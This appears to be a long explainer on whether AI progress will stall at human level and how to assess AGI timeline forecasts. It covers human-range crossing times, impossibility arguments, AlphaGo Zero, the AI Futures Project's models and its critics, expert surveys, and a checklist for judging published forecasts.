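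Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, replies that similar brains don't have to be similarly hard to build. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, although some go hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. A slow one may have a broken fuel tank, which someone could fix in an afternoon because the rest of the car has the design of a fast one. An inventor whose car has just reached the speed of the broken one doesn't have that design and may be centuries away from building a fast car.

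Much of the variation in human intelligence may similarly come from harmful mutations. These would produce a wide range of ability no matter how hard it is to design a better brain, so the similarity of human brains is little evidence of how quickly machines will cross that range. Grace adds that dead people's brains also closely resemble those of living people, yet machines didn't progress quickly from the level of a dead person to that of a living one.

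AI Impacts has also estimated how long machines took to cross all or part of the human range in particular tasks:

| Task | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best player, 2006 | 49 |
| English draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | About level with the best player, 1994 | 38 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Above the best player, 2017 | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional | About 20 |
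| Diagnosing diabetic eye disease | Just below an expert | Expert | About 10 |
| Classifying photographs | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 |

The estimates for StarCraft come from AI Impacts (2020). Some of the dates are rough. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) cites, among other things, a television demonstration and a reported rise in IBM's share price after shareholders saw Arthur Samuel's 1956 program as evidence that it was as good as a beginner. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes that researchers tested some programs only against experts, so it is hard to say when those programs entered the human range. The figure for photographs, from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), compares machines with five untrained people, who got 74% to 89% right, and with the better of two trained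 annotators, who got about 95%.

Even so, most of these crossings took decades, which is strong evidence against the idea that the human range is always narrow. Alexander says in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), a post on his earlier blog Slate Star Codex, that he found Yudkowsky's argument convincing until he saw Grace's data. One explanation he considers is that people are so far above other animals that even the differences between people are large. He imagines a scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If machines took five years to get from zero to 20 and kept improving at the same pace, they would reach the average person 20 years later and Einstein 25 years after that.

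A wide range of human ability makes AI's progress through it slower but doesn't stop it. Chess provides the clearest evidence because both people and programs have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives the best program's rating as about 800 in 1957, 2,902 in 2006 and 3,558 in July 2020. Programs therefore gained about 43 points a year on the way to the top of the human range and 47 a year after passing it. The highest rating any person had reached was 2,882. If human and computer ratings are comparable, that player would score about two points in a hundred games against the 2020 program. Progress in draughts ended in 2007, when researchers proved that perfect play leads to a draw. That limit comes from the game itself, and programs reached it 13 years after catching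 up with the best human player.

The crossing times also depend on the pace of progress, so they are a poor guide to the future if AI now improves faster or in a different way. The three-year crossing for photographs happened after researchers switched to deep neural networks. The time a whole field takes also differs from the time one system takes. AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind, went from random moves to far above human level in three days, but people had already worked on Go programs for decades. The post *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* leaves out such short training runs when it measures the width of the human range, but suggests they may be more relevant to how quickly a future system would pass people. If a general method already exists, a company may only need to train it on a new task.

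### Arguments that human-level AI is impossible

Some critics say that machines can't reach human level. François Chollet, the creator of the Keras software library, argued in 2017 that general intelligence doesn't exist. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. MIRI replies that this average includes worlds without any patterns, where a coin that had come up heads a thousand times would be as likely to land tails next as heads. People couldn't do well in such a world either, but they do well in the actual world because it has patterns to learn. The theorem therefore can't show that people are near the limit of intelligence.

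Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer a mathematical proof. They consider a learner that sees examples of situations and of how people behaved in them. Its task is to find an algorithm A, with a description no longer than some fixed length, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation of size n, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of human-like behaviours in that situation. The fraction is the chance that A would produce a human-like behaviour by picking at random, so A only has to do slightly better than chance. The margin ε(n) can be as small as 1/n or 1/n². If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like and the margin is 0.1%, an algorithm that produces human-like behaviour 1.1% of the time is good enough. The learner only needs a non-negligible chance of finding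 such an algorithm.

Van Rooij and colleagues show that any efficient way to do this would also solve a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which earlier work had shown to be intractable, meaning that the time required grows so fast with the size of the problem that no computer could keep up. They conclude that nobody can create human-like AI by learning from examples in any realistic amount of time, "even under highly idealised conditions" (preprint, quoted by the web developer Baldur Bjarnason, 2023). In a talk abstract for the Society for Mathematical Psychology, van Rooij calls AI systems built in the short run "at best decoys".

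The proof makes generous assumptions about the learner but assumes very little about what the learner has to learn. According to Neerlandistiek's (2024) report on a talk by van Rooij, the result applies "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Learning is often intractable if the examples can follow any pattern, and much easier if they follow patterns that the learner is suited to finding. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) argues that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about how situations and behaviours are distributed. To repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for the kinds of pattern that a particular learning system tends to find. Until then, the proof shows that some imaginable kinds of behaviour are too hard to learn, but not that human behaviour is one of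 them.

Language models already do much better than chance at one human behaviour, choosing the next word. The scaling law gives a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla, which means that the model typically assigns a probability of about 14% to the right token. A random guess among tens of thousands of tokens would give less than 0.01%. The theorem concerns how the difficulty grows as situations get larger, so this result doesn't refute it, but the theorem also sets no limit for situations of the size people actually face. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is also intractable in general, but computers have solved cases with tens of thousands of cities.

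*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) also starts from the difficulty of copying people. It argues that AGI is impossible because it would require a model of systems that mathematics can't adequately model. It dismisses the common reply that brains are physical systems, so computers can do whatever brains do.

Even if the essay is right about that reply, a machine can match a person's results without modelling their brain, as AlphaGo Zero does in Go. Chalmers adds that AI doesn't have to be an ordinary computer program. If brains depend on some physical process that computers can't imitate, engineers might be able to build machines that use the same process. The impossibility arguments are therefore stronger against copying a human mind than against doing a human job as well as people do.

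### Getting beyond imitation

A more practical argument for a barrier is that language models learn from what people write, including their mistakes. If most people give the same wrong answer to a question, a model that predicts text perfectly will usually give it too. Similarly, a model that perfectly imitates a weak chess player will play weak chess. If this argument is right, models should improve quickly while catching up with people and then slow down, even if companies find enough text to train them on.

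However, predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. For example, someone can easily multiply two large prime numbers and write down the product followed by the primes, but a model that sees the product first has to factor it to predict the rest. Similarly, someone reporting an experiment has seen the result, while the model has to work it out. Training a model to predict human text can therefore reward abilities that the writers didn't have, although the model may not acquire them.

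Models can also cancel out individual people's mistakes. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained small language models on the written moves of games from Lichess, a public chess site, without giving them the rules. Each model's training data included only games by players below a certain rating. The researchers then changed the "temperature", a setting that controls how a model chooses among likely moves. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move with the probability it assigns to a player making that move. Near zero, it almost always plays the most likely move.

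With the temperature near zero, models trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000 or up to 1,300 played at about 1,500. To see how, suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move and the other 60% split evenly among three mistakes. A model that always picks the most popular move will find the best one every time, even though most players miss it. If the 60% all made the same mistake, the model would always make it too.

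This explains why the method has limits. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 didn't clearly surpass them, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to less variety in the data. Even the successful models played far below the level of a strong human player. Combining people's judgements can produce a better judgement than any one person's, but it can't easily produce a good idea that none of them had.

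AlphaGo Zero avoided imitation entirely. DeepMind's 2017 paper *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* describes how it learned:

1. A neural network starts with random settings. For any position it estimates how good each move is and which side will win.
2. Before each move, the program uses the network to look ahead through 1,600 simulated continuations. The move it chooses this way is usually better than the network's own first choice.
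3. The program plays both sides to the end of the game, and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network to match the moves chosen by the search and to predict the winner. The improved network then makes the next search better.

After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind also trained the same kind of network on human games. That network predicted human moves more accurately, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for longer, won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017 (also reported in Grace 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*).

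These results are nine years old, but they still show most clearly that machines can learn more than people can teach them. This was possible because the program had the exact rules, could easily play millions of games and always received the result. Companies now train language models by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming because these subjects offer similar advantages. This training makes the models extendible in Chalmers's sense for tasks on which they can practise and get reliable feedback.

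### Limits that greater intelligence can't remove

Other limits depend on the problem. As Grace points out, AI probably can't predict the weather much further ahead than people can, because weather is chaotic. If small errors in a forecast double every two days, measurements ten times as accurate would extend the forecast by less than a week, and measurements a thousand times as accurate would extend it by about 20 days. Similarly, in some computing problems each extra item doubles the work, so a machine a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items.

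Experiments limit progress elsewhere. If a drug takes ten years to develop, and eight of those years are spent on trials that thinking can't shorten, even instant thinking would make development only 1.25 times as fast. Grace imagines a short golden age of science, with extremely fast progress in fields where thinking was the main bottleneck, but not in medicine.

Competition can also hide an improvement, because AI can surpass people in a contest without producing a better result overall. A superhuman prosecutor would win many more cases, but perhaps not if the defendant also had a superhuman lawyer.

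The human standard can also rise if we compare AI with people who use the latest tools. A machine that makes pictures much faster than an artist could in 2015 may be barely faster than an artist with image-generating software. Many achievements are also the work of organisations. Grace notes that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years. A system somewhat more capable than the best physicist would surpass any individual on the project but couldn't do the work of all of them.

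None of these limits is tied to human intelligence. Weather forecasters may already be fairly close to the limit of what is possible, while people designing a new material may be very far from it. If people are close to the limit on a task, a machine can match them but has little room to go further. These limits are therefore better evidence against AI that is superintelligent in every field than against human-level AI.

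A reply to *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* suggests that cost may also slow progress near human level. The human brain is large even compared with AI models, so a system far better than the best people at general tasks may be expensive to build. This too would slow progress without setting a point where it has to stop.

### Work that a computer can check and work that people have to judge

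Mathematics is the best current example of a field where AI can improve without a better human teacher. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Progress didn't stall at the level of a capable mathematician, at least on problems of this kind.

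Since mathematicians wrote these problems and knew the answers, the score can't show that AI has surpassed mathematicians as a group. Unsolved problems are a better test. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. So even in mathematics, how far we can trust a new result depends on whether a computer has checked it.

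In much other work, people have to judge which answer is better, which becomes a problem when a system is about as good as its judges. Suppose a judge compares pairs of answers from an old and a new version of a model, and the new version's answer is always slightly better. The table shows roughly how many comparisons it takes to distinguish the judge's choices from coin tosses, using the usual threshold of two standard errors.

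| How often the judge picks the better answer | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 6 |
| 70% | 25 |
| 55% | 400 |
| 51% | 10,000 |

The number of judgements needed scales as 1 / (p − 0.5)², where p is the judge's accuracy. As the differences between answers become harder to see, p approaches 0.5 and training requires more judgements. At 0.5, training does not improve the model. If judges prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, p is below 0.5 and training makes the model worse. This limit is the strongest reason to expect a slowdown near human level in particular, because it depends directly on how capable people are.

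Judges can often recognize a better answer than they could have produced, so the slowdown may come well above their own level. A diner can tell that a meal is good without being able to cook it. Using groups of judges helps too. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, AI Impacts explains that researchers usually grade both programs and individual doctors against the combined opinion of several experts. A program can surpass every doctor on this test, but the test can't show that it is better than the panel, because every disagreement with the panel counts as an error. People can also judge some work by results that don't depend on opinion, such as whether a patient goes blind or a business makes money. These results are more reliable but may take years.

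The evidence from work that relies on judgement is consistent with a slowdown but doesn't show a barrier. In METR's November update, models still did badly at designing AI evaluations, but they did better than models from a year earlier. Some of what models learn from mathematics and programming may therefore carry over to work that is harder to check, although nobody knows how much.

No known barrier stops AI at human level in general, and there probably isn't one. But a system that surpasses people in Go or mathematics may have done so because those fields have exact rules and quick, reliable feedback. Its success is good evidence about other tasks with the same advantages, but much weaker evidence about running a company, setting a research agenda or settling a moral question. AGI would have to handle many tasks that lack those advantages, so a forecast that AI will reach human level in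 them needs evidence from those tasks or very similar ones.

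## Turning the evidence into a forecast

After the earlier steps, a forecaster has separate judgements about how long the trend may last, how well benchmarks represent real work and whether AI research will speed up. One way to combine them is to list the courses the trend might take, give each a probability, and estimate the chance that systems would reach a given threshold by a given year in each case. The figures in this example are invented.

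| What the trend does | Probability | Chance of reaching the threshold in time | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Slows | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Stops | 20% | 5% | 1% |

The products add up to 50%. The chance in the first row is below 100% because systems could stay on the trend and still fail at work the measure leaves out. A more sceptical forecaster might accept all three chances but give the rows probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40%. The total would then be 16% + 12% + 2%, or 30%.

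The forecast depends most on the probability that the trend continues. Moving ten percentage points from "continues" to "stops" lowers the total by 7.5 points, while moving ten from "slows" to "stops" lowers it by 2.5. Cutting the chance of human-level AI if the trend continues from 80% to 70% lowers the total by 5 points. Raising the chance if progress stops from 5% to 15% adds only 2 points, so there is little reason to debate that estimate at length.

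The table has no row for acceleration. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment written for governments, covers possibilities from a plateau to an acceleration. If 15 of the 50 percentage points for "continues" were moved to a faster trend with a 95% chance of success, the total would rise by only about 2 points, because the ordinary trend was already likely to reach the threshold. Moving the same 15 points would add 9 points for a harder threshold that systems had a 20% chance of reaching on the ordinary trend and an 80% chance of reaching on the faster one.

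### The AI Futures Project's method

The AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024, revises its forecasts every few months. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, a system so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The first version of the group's current model used METR's time horizons to estimate when an Automated Coder would arrive. The estimate depends on the present horizon, its doubling time and the horizon an Automated Coder would need.

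Nobody can measure the required horizon in advance. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of it from three years of work at 80% success to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. The table shows how long simple exponential growth would take, starting from 1.5 hours, the best 80% horizon in April 2026.

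| Required horizon | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 working years | 66 months | 48 months |
| 1 working year | 57 months | 42 months |

The new doubling time brings the forecast date forward by 18 months and the lower requirement by 9. Even with both changes, the plain exponential reaches the threshold in late 2029, over a year after Kokotajlo's published median of mid-2028. His full model gives an earlier date partly because it includes AI speeding up research.

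In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) turned to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They found its end point easier to estimate. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. The next table changes one of these inputs at a time.

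| Change | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months, from surveys of Anthropic's staff | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 4, from one of those surveys | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2, the upper figure in a METR study | May 2029 |
| Required uplift of 32, the median in the full model | September 2028 |

The largest differences come from the present uplift, which should be the easiest of the three to measure. METR thought its figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part in the study. Anthropic's staff probably overestimate the uplift.

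Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, and a third method extends this trend to the revenue the forecasters would expect of a company with an Automated Coder. All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. But he chose the inputs for all three, and each method feeds into the same model of how AI improves. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that its authors may have unknowingly picked inputs that confirmed their existing views.

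The forecasters then use their judgement to adjust the results. Brendan Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, which he cut to 60% because the model might be missing something. The table gives the medians of Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes Lifland as ranked first in a RAND forecasting programme.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
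|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In August, Kokotajlo's 80% interval ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. They use the same model and much of the same evidence, so the difference shows how much the forecasts depend on judgement. Both forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so neither accounts for regulation or a pause.

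### titotal's critique of the AI 2027 model

The group became famous for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by a computational physicist who writes as titotal (2025), examines the calculations behind the scenario's dates. Its most serious objection is to the "superexponential" curve that many of the model's simulations used for time horizons. Each doubling on that curve took 10% less time than the one before.

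If the first doubling takes T months, all the later ones together take a finite time:

T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10T

If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whatever it was at the start. Ten doublings take 33 months and twenty take 44. A system whose horizon starts a thousand times shorter, about ten doublings behind, therefore reaches any distant threshold less than a year later. On an ordinary exponential with five-month doublings, it would arrive 50 months later. The forecast date depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve and little on METR's measurements.

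titotal found neither a good theoretical reason for this curve nor a good match with past data, and the model did not allow for uncertainty about the 10%. *The practical value of flawed models*, a largely approving response, describes an earlier run of the code in which its author had set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* is less convinced, and argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data.

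Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and agreed to change the write-up. He had released an updated model shortly before the critique appeared, but titotal thought most of the objections still applied to it. Lifland replied that it was still the least bad model available, and that publishing it let others see the reasoning and improve on it. That is a good reason to publish the model, but it doesn't make the dates more reliable. By August 2026 Lifland and his colleagues were listing disagreement about superexponential growth among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons, which was one reason they switched to coding uplift.

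### Revisions since METR's November report

On 5 November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's contribution alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times its past rate. In August, even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of theirs, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

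The update forecasts two further milestones. A company with a Superhuman AI Researcher would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. All the forecasters, including Kokotajlo, now think the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had given the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance before 2029. Their methods give these dates for it:

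| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which ideas to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the gains in productivity that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the full model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

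The agreement between these dates is less impressive than it seems, because the methods rely heavily on Anthropic's data and METR's interpretation of them, and most of those data aren't public. The last row also keeps the structure of a model that had just failed badly. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later. They reached no firm conclusion about why the model had been wrong, and they warned that they had published quickly and might have made errors.

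Mother Jones reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's. This is good evidence against assuming that the whole industry has doubled its speed, but weaker evidence against an early date for the first Superhuman AI Researcher, since only one company has to build it.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the revisions but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected case, and says many of these revisions should have come months earlier.

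Forecasters had also recently moved their dates later. After GPT-5 came out, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the chance of fully automated AI research before 2028, because progress that year had not been unusually fast. When Kokotajlo lengthened his own forecast, Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, declared that AGI was not coming in 2027. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) finds that, among the forecasters it follows, only Todd moved his date earlier in 2025, while everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved theirs earlier. Such swings suggest that forecasters give too much weight to the latest few models. The November revisions rest on better evidence than most, but they too depend heavily on a single report.

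### Panels, surveys and prediction sites

Another approach is to ask many people and report the median. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from April and May. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

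1. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
2. It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The often-quoted date of 2050 is the median forecast assuming that happens. Multiplying the probabilities in that forecast by 80% gives approximate probabilities without the assumption.

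| By | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Without that condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional probability reaches 50% around 2057, so the condition alone moves the median by about seven years. The calculation is rough because it multiplies the medians of two separate questions. The forecast is also for the year in which most panelists agree that AGI exists, which may be some time after it is built.

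This kind of question is easy to misread, as *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out about an earlier result from the same panel. The average expert expected 23% of panelists to say in 2030 that AI had followed the "rapid" scenario. The Institute first reported this as a 23% probability of the scenario and later corrected the wording. An expert could answer 23% while being sure the scenario won't happen, if they expect 23% of the panel to choose it by mistake.

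In July 2026, the community forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The second question has additional requirements, such as assembling a model car with a robot's help. The Institute's definition excludes physical work, so neither Metaculus date is directly comparable with the Institute's date of 2050.

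AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date for machines being able to fully automate every occupation was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should not be 69 years later than the first. The researchers evidently interpreted the two questions differently, and their answers are weak evidence for any exact date.

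80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews forecasts from five groups of experts. Every group had moved its dates earlier in recent years, but the review finds none of them especially reliable. It concludes that the forecasts neither establish nor rule out AGI before 2030.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they treat inventing AI methods, developing products, and adopting those products as separate stages. A benchmark measures only the first stage, and other factors limit how fast the later ones can happen.

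Mistakes in medicine or transport can cause serious harm, so organisations in these fields test new systems slowly, and regulators often require them to. Companies also have to reorganise their work before they benefit much from a new technology. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners redesigned their buildings and production lines around them, which took decades. Some knowledge comes only from using a system in the real world. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, had to improve them gradually on public roads, because they could not run millions of risky trials as quickly as a program can play Go.

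Narayanan and Kapoor also question the comparison with unaided people, since people with AI tools will keep improving too.

The argument from slow adoption is strongest for effects on the economy. Most forecasters expected little change in GDP or employment by now, and they were right, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). But slow adoption doesn't prevent a system from reaching human level in a laboratory. The argument is also weaker for AI research, because AI companies can adopt their own tools immediately. OpenAI's researchers already use its agents heavily, although the agents still fail more than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks.

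Experts are divided about whether AI will resemble earlier technologies. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them to place AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. On average, they gave a 35% chance that it would match the impact of electricity, and the same chance that it would reach one of the two higher levels, those of agriculture (24%) and the rise of humans (11%).

### Definitions and views about the trend

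Changing the definition of human-level intelligence can affect a forecast as much as changing one's view of the trend. In the invented example, a stricter definition might lower the three chances from 80%, 30% and 5% to 40%, 10% and 1%. The first forecaster's answer would then fall from 50% to 23%, which is lower than the sceptic's answer under the original definition.

Definitions probably explain much of the four-year gap between the two Metaculus dates, since the same community answered both questions. They don't explain the much larger gap between the AI Futures Project and the expert panel. TED-AI has to beat the *top* experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is in most respects harder than the Institute's definition, yet the Project's forecasters give roughly even odds that it will arrive before 2028. The panel's definition adds a cost limit and a vote, but these are unlikely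 to explain a gap of two decades. Most of the disagreement must be about how fast AI will improve, though some may arise because the panel answered six months before METR's report.

Forecasters show the same disagreement on a precisely defined question. The Institute asked when a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours on METR's tasks. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. If the horizon doubled every four months from 1.5 hours in April 2026, it would reach eight hours in February 2027.

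The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. Their median forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 implies that horizons double about every seven months. At that pace, horizons would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. But the experts' median date for eight hours was 2030, which would require growth to slow sharply soon after December 2026. The two medians may come from different people, but together they suggest that many experts expected an early slowdown.

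Some of the spread would remain even if everyone agreed on definitions, because each forecaster is unsure. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from individual experts' uncertainty and half from disagreement between them, neither of which shows in a group's median date.

### How recent forecasts have done

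Todd scored forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own. Most were too slow.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of programming, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
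| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The worst misses were in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians have not yet fully checked the result. Todd had given a 7% chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

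According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that a reader who took a leader's "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

These errors are not independent. Todd attributes his partly to assuming that the faster trend since 2024 might fade, and anyone who assumed the same would have guessed too low on several rows of the table. The record is good evidence that forecasters missed one acceleration, but weaker evidence that they always guess too low. Simon and Minsky predicted too much progress in the 1960s, and Musk did the same in his forecast for 2025.

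*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures, but it was more accurate than many forecasts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. By August they put it at 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and how they combined them. At 65%, the takeoff that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They were grading their own work, but they published the details, and Todd also ranks the scenario among the more accurate forecasts.

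Individual measures vary widely around the average. The scenario expected the largest AI company to earn $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. In August, the measure of how much AI speeds up research was much further behind the scenario than most of the others. Three months later, Lifland and colleagues took METR's report to mean that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Research may have accelerated that quickly, but the reversal also shows how uncertain estimates of the speed-up are.

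### Judging a published forecast

1. Write down the milestone in terms that events could prove wrong. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* does this for Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI", and explains why the forecast will probably fail.
2. Find the conditions. "If AGI arrives before 2100" and "with no deliberate slowdown" both make the quoted date earlier than an unconditional one would be.
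3. Check whether the date is a median, a mean or a single most likely year. *AI 2027* described its authors' most likely course of events, which was earlier than their median.
4. Change the most uncertain input and recalculate. If nobody has measured that input, as with the horizon an Automated Coder needs, give a range of dates.
5. Count sources of evidence separately from methods. Five extrapolations from one company's data share that company's errors.
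6. Read the forecaster's previous versions, and see whether the date has moved with each new model.
7. Work out what the forecast implies for the next six months. For instance, an 80% horizon that doubles every four months should grow 2.8-fold in that time, and a forecaster who expects this should say in advance what result would change the date.
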